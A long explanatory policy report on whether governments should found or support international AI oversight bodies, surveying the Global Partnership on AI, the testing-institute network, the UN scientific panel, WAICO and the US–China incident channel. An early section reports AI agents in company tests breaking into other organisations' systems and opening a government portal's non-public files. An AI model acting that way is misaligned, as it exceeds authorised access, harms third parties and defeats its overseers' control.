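# Should governments found or encourage international AI oversight bodies?

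## What AI oversight bodies do, and how a government can support one

An AI oversight body is an organisation that assesses, sets standards for, verifies or restricts the development and use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government can found an international body of this kind by proposing it, leading the negotiation of its charter and paying much of its early cost. It can instead support a body that others lead, by joining it or by providing money, staff, access or political backing. Or it can do neither and rely on its own laws.

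At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the outgoing UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027 (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). At the Assembly's high-level week this year, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

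AI oversight became pressing in 2026 because AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, gained access to real systems without authorisation. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets. OpenAI said this was an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a later review found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. November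 outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which some suspected were linked to AI, had ordinary technical causes, and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found no reported evidence of a link.

A government deciding what to do needs to know when founding a body serves it better than supporting one, what happened to the bodies that governments sponsored in the past, and what changes when private companies hold the technology.

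### Frontier AI, home states and middle powers

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, noted that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Regulators need something they can measure, and several have chosen the computing power used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the threshold that had emerged for extra scrutiny, which was expected to rise. Computing power serves as a proxy for a model's capabilities because developers choose the size of a training run beforehand but often learn what the model can do only afterwards. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres less necessary, so a permanent threshold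 in a charter would probably become outdated.

A home state is the state whose law governs a frontier AI company, at present chiefly the United States or China. It can give the company direct orders. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reported. A middle power, such as Norway, Finland or Singapore, has diplomatic or technical weight but no company at the frontier. It cannot issue such orders, which is much of the reason an international body appeals to it.

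### Five functions

Many proposals for an AI body name a model, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), without specifying which of that model's functions the new body would perform. Two publications from 2023 offer ways to sort these proposals. Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight functions, four in research and four in rulemaking. The research functions are conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The rulemaking functions are setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, then reviewed 49 proposals and grouped them under seven institutional models.

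Five functions remain if one keeps only the work that amounts to oversight and separates tasks that different organisations could do.

| Function | In Ho and colleagues | In Maas and Villalobos | An existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Standard-setting | Set standards; support their implementation | Norm-setting; coordination of policy | International Civil Aviation Organization |
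| Verification | Monitor compliance | Part of enforcement | IAEA |
| Convening states in an emergency | No separate entry | Stabilisation and emergency response | World Health Organization |
| Restricting development or use | Control inputs | Part of enforcement | Nuclear Suppliers Group |

Scientific assessment means establishing what experts know and leaving the response to governments. The climate panel's assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. State representatives review its key summaries line by line, but any amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. An AI panel would have less evidence to assess. Maas and Villalobos relay the objections that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the climate panel and that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data. The General Assembly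 nevertheless set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reports that Guterres has asked experts from the frontier companies to engage with it.

Standard-setting turns such knowledge into rules that national regulators can adopt. States have reason to follow the aviation organisation's standards because other states can close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification. Ho and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement for AI, in which states restrict imports of systems from uncertified countries. Their main worry is that international standard-setting is slow, and they suggest that smaller groups of frontier states, or of like-minded states with the right expertise, may have to deal with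 urgent risks first. Technical standards may be easier to agree on than political ones. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that US and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to work together on ethical ones.

Verification means that someone other than the party that made a commitment checks whether that party is keeping it. Ho and colleagues describe a range of methods that differ in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, which is not verification, strictly defined. In more intrusive methods, an organisation reviews whether a country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and visit them, roughly as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. The more intrusive the method, the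 harder it is to get states to consent. Trager and colleagues, whose proposal Maas and Villalobos summarise, would have an international organisation certify national regulators and leave the inspection of companies to those regulators. This keeps trade secrets within the country, but other states must trust a regulator that answers to the company's own government.

Convening states in an emergency requires an agreed trigger. The World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern, and a 1986 convention provides for early notification of nuclear accidents, but both respond to events that have already happened. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by heads of government, proposes an earlier trigger: an institution could convene states once models pass set levels of capability. That would leave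 time to act before any harm, but it would require model tests that states trust, so this function depends more on verification than an accident alarm does. The call leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

Restriction goes furthest, because the body or its members withhold something. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, coordinates controls on exports of nuclear goods. For AI, advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already limit what they sell to China without an international AI body directing them. Belfield proposes turning such controls into a treaty under which only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the best chips. Others have proposed a single international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development. One of them, Daniel Dewey, admitted that this might be politically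 intractable.

This sorting leaves out joint research and the sharing of benefits, but some governments want them in return for taking part. Guterres's summit produced a proposal for shared regional pools of processors, so that poorer countries would have a basic level of computing power. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that a Russian draft resolution, which a UN committee approved in late November, calls for wider access to AI for developing nations. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg that the UN often reacts only once its members agree sufficiently on an issue, and Goldberg sees sharp differences between developed and developing countries over what makes AI dangerous. A founder that offers only inspections may persuade few of the governments whose first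 concern is access to join.

After 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, which builds on Maas and Villalobos, listed red lines (acts that no developer may commit) separately from safety standards, and separated the choice of institution from the question of what the rules should achieve. Belfield put the functions in chronological order. Domestic regulation comes first. National AI safety institutes, the government teams that test models, then run evaluations together, agree on safeguards, begin to monitor compliance and finally try out data-centre inspections. A government on that path would start by backing a network and might end as co-founder of an agency. Belfield thought this could take years or decades, longer than Guterres's one year. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded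 that much of its value lies in concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what is politically thinkable. AI need not closely resemble nuclear technology for these uses, but they also don't make the IAEA a template to copy.

### Forms of support, from strongest to weakest

In descending order of commitment, a government can propose and lead an oversight body, fund it, host it, lend it staff and testing capacity, grant it access to companies, join it, endorse it or stay out.

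A government that leads the founding of an oversight body writes the first draft of the charter and takes the blame if the effort fails. China led the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). A leader does not always get the body it proposed. In 2018, France and Canada set out to create an intergovernmental panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the initiative became the Global Partnership on AI.

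Governments can fund an oversight body through assessed contributions, which are membership fees set by a formula and made compulsory by the charter, or through voluntary gifts, which the donor can stop at any time. Companies could also contribute. Rumman Chowdhury, in a proposal that Maas and Villalobos review, would have every company that builds or uses generative AI pay without conditions, so that payment buys no influence. A government can also host a body, which costs less than funding a whole one and suits small states. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, also in that review, want a neutral country as host to limit political conflict.

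Few governments have staff and testing capacity to lend. According to UN figures reported in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country with a safety institute may help a young oversight body more by seconding a dozen testers than by giving a larger sum of money, since the body could not easily hire such testers itself.

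Access to companies is in the middle of the list, but it is arguably more useful for verification than anything above it. Only a home state can order a developer to open its models to outsiders. Ho and colleagues feared that even a joint safety research project would struggle to get adequate access. A middle power has to bargain, and its best leverage is its market. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they may sell. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the call.

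A government that joins an oversight body accepts the duties in its charter, normally in return for a vote. Some bodies also influence states outside their membership. Many states apply the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, without being full members, because they see an advantage in it. Endorsing a call for oversight, unlike joining a body, creates no binding duties. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore endorsed the September call, arguing that AI risks cross borders, but the text creates no agency or testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out.

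A government that stays out of new AI oversight bodies can still regulate AI at home in ways that affect other countries, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt an existing organisation. These are three of the five approaches to international AI governance that Maas and Villalobos identify, and the other two involve new institutions. Staying out of a body is also different from opposing it. When a UN committee voted on the Russian draft on AI governance, 79 states supported it and 57 voted against, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States had led the General Assembly's resolution on safe AI in March 2024.

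A government can therefore pick a different form of support for each function. A middle power with a respected testing institute but no frontier company, for example, could found a body that sets testing standards, where it has expertise, and back the UN's scientific panel with experts and money. It might only endorse a verification body until a state where frontier companies are based agrees to let inspectors in. The United States might instead leave the standards body to others and support it by providing access to developers, which those others lack. Dividing the work has a drawback, because a standards body needs test results and inspectors need standards to inspect against. Ho and colleagues grouped their functions for that reason, while leaving open whether new or existing organisations should carry them out.

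## The international AI bodies governments have already set up

As of December 2026, a government that wants to back an AI body can choose among five arrangements. The Global Partnership on AI and the UN's scientific panel study the technology and advise governments. A network of national testing institutes, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, works on how to measure what models can do. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads, promises its members training, technology and common technical standards. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of serious incidents.

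### The Global Partnership on AI

In G7 talks during 2019, the United States resisted France and Canada's plan for a panel on AI because officials in the first Trump administration feared it would burden companies with rules. They changed their minds in May 2020, having come to see the panel as a way for democracies to respond to China. It opened the next month as the Global Partnership on AI, with 14 countries and the European Union as members. Its experts wrote reports and ran pilot projects in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation.

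The founders paid for most of the expert work. Canada pledged up to C$10 million over five years for a support centre in Montreal, and Quebec added C$5 million. Training a single frontier model now costs far more than these sums. France supported a second centre in Paris through Inria, its national institute for computer science. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, hosted the secretariat.

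The partnership never had power over a company or a member state, so its value depends on whether anyone used its advice. The strongest example of advice that may have been used is from 2023, when members of the responsible-AI group argued that no company should release a generative model without a reliable tool for detecting the model's output. The EU's AI Act, which became law a year later, requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Many others were asking for watermarks at the time, so the partnership's influence on the law is uncertain.

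In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's AI programme. It kept its name, and because every OECD country joined, membership rose from 29 to 44. The merger gave France and Canada's project a permanent home but ended its separate identity. China never joined. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, describes WAICO as developing countries' counterpart to the partnership. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, and Serbia hosted the partnership's summit in 2024.

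### The Bletchley summit, the Safety Report and the institute network

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration created no institution and no duties. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should be able to test new models before release. Britain paid for the summit and turned a task force, into which it had already put £100 million, into the first national AI safety institute.

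The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and the British institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, and the second, published in February 2026, had more than 100. Some thirty governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. This makes the report much faster to produce than a climate assessment, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore the findings, since none of them has agreed to the wording. The United States declined to back the second edition, according to *Time* magazine, and the report appeared anyway. This is one of the easiest bodies for a small government to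 support, because the government mainly has to supply a competent nominee.

The network of institutes began with a statement of intent at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. The United States chaired its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China set up a counterpart institute in 2025 but did not join the network. Kenya has since signed the WAICO agreement.

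The members' main joint product is a series of testing exercises. In the first, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second exercise covered ten languages and found safeguards slightly weaker outside English. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents. This work is useful groundwork for verification, because one country's test result means little to another if their laboratories would score the same model differently. But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so the testers needed no company's permission.

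Institutes have needed separate agreements to test unreleased models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, under terms both companies had accepted voluntarily. Joining the network did not give its other members the same access.

The institutes then changed their names and some of their aims. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to evaluate foreign as well as American systems and to guard against what it considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. In December 2025 the network's members also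 dropped "safety" from its title, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Work on test methods continued, but the changes show that networks are vulnerable when a leading member elects a new government, because they have no charter to keep their purpose steady.

Britain's gains were mostly at home. It has a testing institute that companies take seriously, runs the secretariat of the Safety Report, and coordinates the network. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to deploy a model, but no outside body enforces that promise. Britain had less success keeping the summits focused on safety, since founding a series of summits gives each later host the chance to change its purpose. France gave the February 2025 summit a broader agenda that included investment,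 and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement. India, the host in February 2026, made the theme AI's impact on development.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

An advisory body appointed by António Guterres recommended the UN panel. Member states agreed to it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations on the panel's terms. The General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI.

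Guterres chose the candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most of America's European allies voted in favour. An AI company's home state can therefore fail to stop such a panel from being created. It can still make the panel's work harder, because companies under its law hold the most important evidence and the resolution gives the experts no right to demand it.

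The panel must give the UN a summary report every year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The resolution scheduled the first report for the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and its 2027 session will be in New York. It cannot adopt binding rules, but it lets poorer countries question experts and richer states, which few of them could do at Bletchley.

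The panel's work overlaps a good deal with the Safety Report, and Bengio also sits on the panel. The report has the advantages of a narrower subject, general-purpose AI and its risks, and of not depending on a UN vote. Nearly every state had a say in creating the panel, which may make its findings easier to accept for governments that see the Bletchley summit as a Western project. A government with only a few qualified scientists might reasonably nominate the same people to both.

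The UN Secretariat supports the panel and the Dialogue, and voluntary contributions have to cover much of what the regular budget does not. Costa Rica and Spain gained standing as brokers and gave up little in return. Guterres won the UN a permanent place in the debate. He leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will inherit a body that the main home country of AI developers voted against.

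### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai a year later. Representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a second ceremony on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC counted 37 members by early August: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By November there were 38.

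Waico's members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese research centre's estimate relayed by SESEC. They account for a much smaller share of frontier AI development, almost all of it Chinese. No G7 or EU country signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. Beijing invited the European Commission to join, according to a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur cited in Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, an Azerbaijani news item. The Commission had by then signed up to Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI supply chains.

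#### Powers and purpose

Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may create subsidiary bodies and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) gives the aim as international cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC lists more concrete priorities for WAICO: training people and widening access to AI in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with others that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI.

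Apart from standard-setting, this work lies outside oversight. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, along with making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Standards can spread without legal force. If Chinese suppliers provide a country's models and data centres, and WAICO trains its officials, the suppliers' technical norms become the convenient default. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. WAICO is too new for its record to show which.

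#### Ratification, votes and money

After the signing, members still had to approve the agreement to complete the founding. China was the first to do so, through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November. The Russian government has also accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*.

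It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it. The date may apply only to the decree. If it also applies to the agreement, WAICO came into legal existence little more than two weeks after its first approval, which would suggest that it needs very few ratifications.

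Neither the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement nor Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives a ratification threshold, a voting rule or a budget. SESEC's fuller summary describes the Council but not how it votes, and in August WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. These details matter to prospective members because a Council that works by consensus would let any member block a standard it disliked, while majority voting combined with voluntary funding could give the largest donor a great deal of informal influence. Prospective members can ask China for the full text and any draft budget, since China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications.

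#### What China has gained so far

China gained a headquarters in Shanghai, a large founding membership and Guterres's attendance at the signing. It also gained a forum for the principles in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, chiefly respect for national sovereignty and a leading role for the UN. As host, it presumably bears much of the early cost. The rich democracies have not joined, and China has to accommodate the countries that did. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics, which some other members welcomed, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The Iranian officials also called for affordable access to computing power, criticised "unilateral coercive measures" and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a deadly attack on an Iranian school.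 If the organisation becomes a platform for such disputes, it will find it harder to recruit the rich democracies.

WAICO could matter more to oversight than its present agenda suggests, because China, its founder, could let members examine Chinese developers' models before release. No other member could arrange this. The official descriptions of the agreement include no such offer.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

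US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

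Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House four days later. The meeting launched the bilateral dialogue on AI but left the two countries' technological competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House then announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

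Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the comparison leaves out the difficulty of knowing when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI incident may begin inside a company, which will often know about it before its government does. For the channel to work, each state therefore needs a domestic rule requiring developers to report incidents quickly, an agreed definition of a serious incident, and someone on the other side with authority to answer.

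#### Whether the channel works

VOA (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November and that senior officials had so far relied mostly on direct contact. Bessent had said the week before that the two sides would use their talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happened, it would be the closest the two countries' testers have come to a common method.

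Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and to launch no major operation without a person taking part. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In Xinhua's more general account, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese readout also promised greater cooperation on AI. Washington had published no account of its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

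Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting added two political promises to the September agreement, but none of these accounts reports that the incident channel had begun to operate.

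The G20 summit in Miami is due on 14 and 15 December, so it has produced only an agenda so far. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the United States, as host, has reduced the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and wants the meeting to concentrate on deregulation, energy and technological innovation. That agenda is unpromising for new oversight. A meeting there between Presidents Trump and Xi, their fourth of the year, might be more useful, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that people expected one. Trump has since told reporters that China would have some form of representation but did not say who would come, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026).

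#### What each side gained and gave up

Neither country has given up much for the arrangement. Neither government has announced a secretariat or budget for it, and the United States has made no concession on chips in return. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China has kept a relationship with Trump that may help it prevent further controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Trump was Xi's best option for that reason.

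This means the arrangement takes little effort to maintain but could easily lapse. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has only two years left in office. A treaty or a permanent staff would help the channel survive a change of president or a dispute over exports.

Other governments can't join, but a middle power could offer a venue or technical advice. It could also ask both countries to pass on warnings about incidents that might cross its borders, though for now it has no right to receive them.

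### Whether any of these bodies can inspect or compel a developer

Suppose a developer in California refused to let foreign experts examine a model the experts believed was dangerous. The Global Partnership could publish a study, the UN panel could describe the risk in its next report, and states could complain at the Global Dialogue. WAICO's Council has no American member and, according to official descriptions, no authority over companies. China could raise the matter in its dialogue with the United States, whose government has the power to give the developer an order but would decide for itself whether to do so.

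The British AI Security Institute would have a better chance than any of these because it already works with the main developers, though it has access only with their consent. The network it belongs to has no inspectors of its own and no treaty that would allow it to send them.

The European Union's AI Office, which takes part in the network, comes closest to having real power. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the EU's AI Act and cover models on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model in-house or sells it only elsewhere may escape them. The AI Office can't share its powers with other governments, such as Kenya's or Japan's, so a government that joins the network gains colleagues who can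 test models but no right to test them itself.

The OECD runs a voluntary scheme in which companies report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, but no inspector checks their answers. The US–China channel has the same limitation, since each government would decide what to disclose about its own developers.

None of the five arrangements can inspect a frontier developer against its will or order it to stop. The strongest compulsory measure of 2026, the American directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models, came from one government acting alone. The arrangements also cannot convene states when a model passes an agreed level of capability, as the leaders who signed Finland's September call proposed. Pax Silica is the closest to a club for restriction, because the United States and nine partners agreed in November to act together against the theft and smuggling of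 sensitive AI technology. It protects its members' supply chains but does not examine what their own companies build.

The table sets the bodies against the five functions. "None" means that the body has no announced role of that kind.

| Body | Scientific assessment | Standard-setting | Verification | Convening states in an emergency | Restricting development or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, within the OECD | Expert reports | Advice and voluntary principles | None; the OECD collects companies' own reports | None | None |
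| International AI Safety Report | Regular reviews of the evidence | None | None | None | None |
| Network of national institutes | Joint research on testing | Shared test methods, not binding | Members test models where companies consent or domestic law allows | None | None |
| UN scientific panel | Annual summary report | None | None | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses the panel's work | Discussion only | None | None; it meets once a year | None |
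| WAICO | Joint research planned | Harmonisation of technical standards planned | None | None | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Exchange of testing practice planned | "Joint guardrails" announced without a text | None | Incident alerts between the two states; not operating in mid-November | Political promise on military use, without published terms |

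## How to choose between founding a body, backing another's and doing neither

A government can make this choice by answering four questions in order. The first is whether the task needs several states. If one state can do it alone, domestic law is enough. The second is whether a suitable body already exists. If one does, backing it will usually cost less than founding another. If none does, the third and fourth questions are what this government can supply that others cannot, and whether its leadership would attract or repel the states whose membership matters. The answers to these two determine who should lead a new body. Because the answers can differ between functions, a government should go through the questions once for each.

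### Does the task need several states?

One argument for acting jointly is that AI risks cross borders. When an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, Australian rules on how Australians use AI offered little protection against a company based abroad.

Each state also gains from the restraint of others. Suppose a safety test delays the release of a model by three months. If only one government requires the test, its developers fall three months behind their foreign rivals, and its citizens are still exposed to the rivals' untested models. If every state where developers are based requires it, no developer falls behind. Each government might therefore accept the rule if it were sure the others were applying it, and a joint body could provide that assurance.

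The United States rejects this reasoning. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance must be local because it serves the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either purely symbolic or sacrifice national self-determination. He also said that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and isolates developing countries, and that centralised control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny.

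The argument from local needs works for the examples in Kratsios's speech. He wanted American law to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers, and countries can reasonably differ on all four. But none of these examples involves a model that harms people abroad. The United States could reply that each country should control its own developers in such cases. That reply has some force, since the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models needed no international body. But every other country would then depend on a government it does not elect and whose checks on developers it cannot verify. The United States would be in the same position with Chinese developers.

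It's harder to accept that international bodies must be either symbolic or a threat to self-determination. States that follow international aviation standards still run their own regulators. A scientific panel takes no powers from anyone, although Kratsios might call it symbolic. His objection is most convincing against a body that restricts development, since one able to halt a training run would take that decision away from national governments.

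Safety rules may also protect large companies, as Kratsios warned, because these companies can more easily afford the lawyers and testers needed to comply. A rule that applies only above a computing threshold reduces this problem by exempting small developers. The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported in September that company leaders had joined the US government in opposing regulation, which suggests they didn't expect rules to shield them from competitors. But Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the UN Security Council the same month to cooperate internationally on the risks.

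Whether joint oversight isolates developing countries depends on what the body does. A certification scheme would isolate them if few could afford to join, but a panel that included their scientists would not. Many developing countries must have been among the 117 states that voted for the UN's panel. At the same summit, Guterres made nearly the opposite complaint to Kratsios's, warning that a handful of countries and a few billionaires should not decide AI's future (Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*).

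The best reply to Kratsios, drawn from his own speech, is that the United States has a commercial reason to accept some outside testing. He conceded that policy frameworks which safeguard the public interest are necessary to earn the public's trust, and that a lack of trust limits the adoption of AI in America. He also said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Those users need reasons for trust too, and an American regulator vouching for American exports is a weak one. Kratsios offered foreign governments data centres that they would own, but owning a data centre does not show a government what a model trained elsewhere can do.

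The United States has kept to its position at the UN. According to Yeni Şafak, Kratsios told the Security Council in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", and he urged other countries to legislate for their own people. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi Jinping's approach. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

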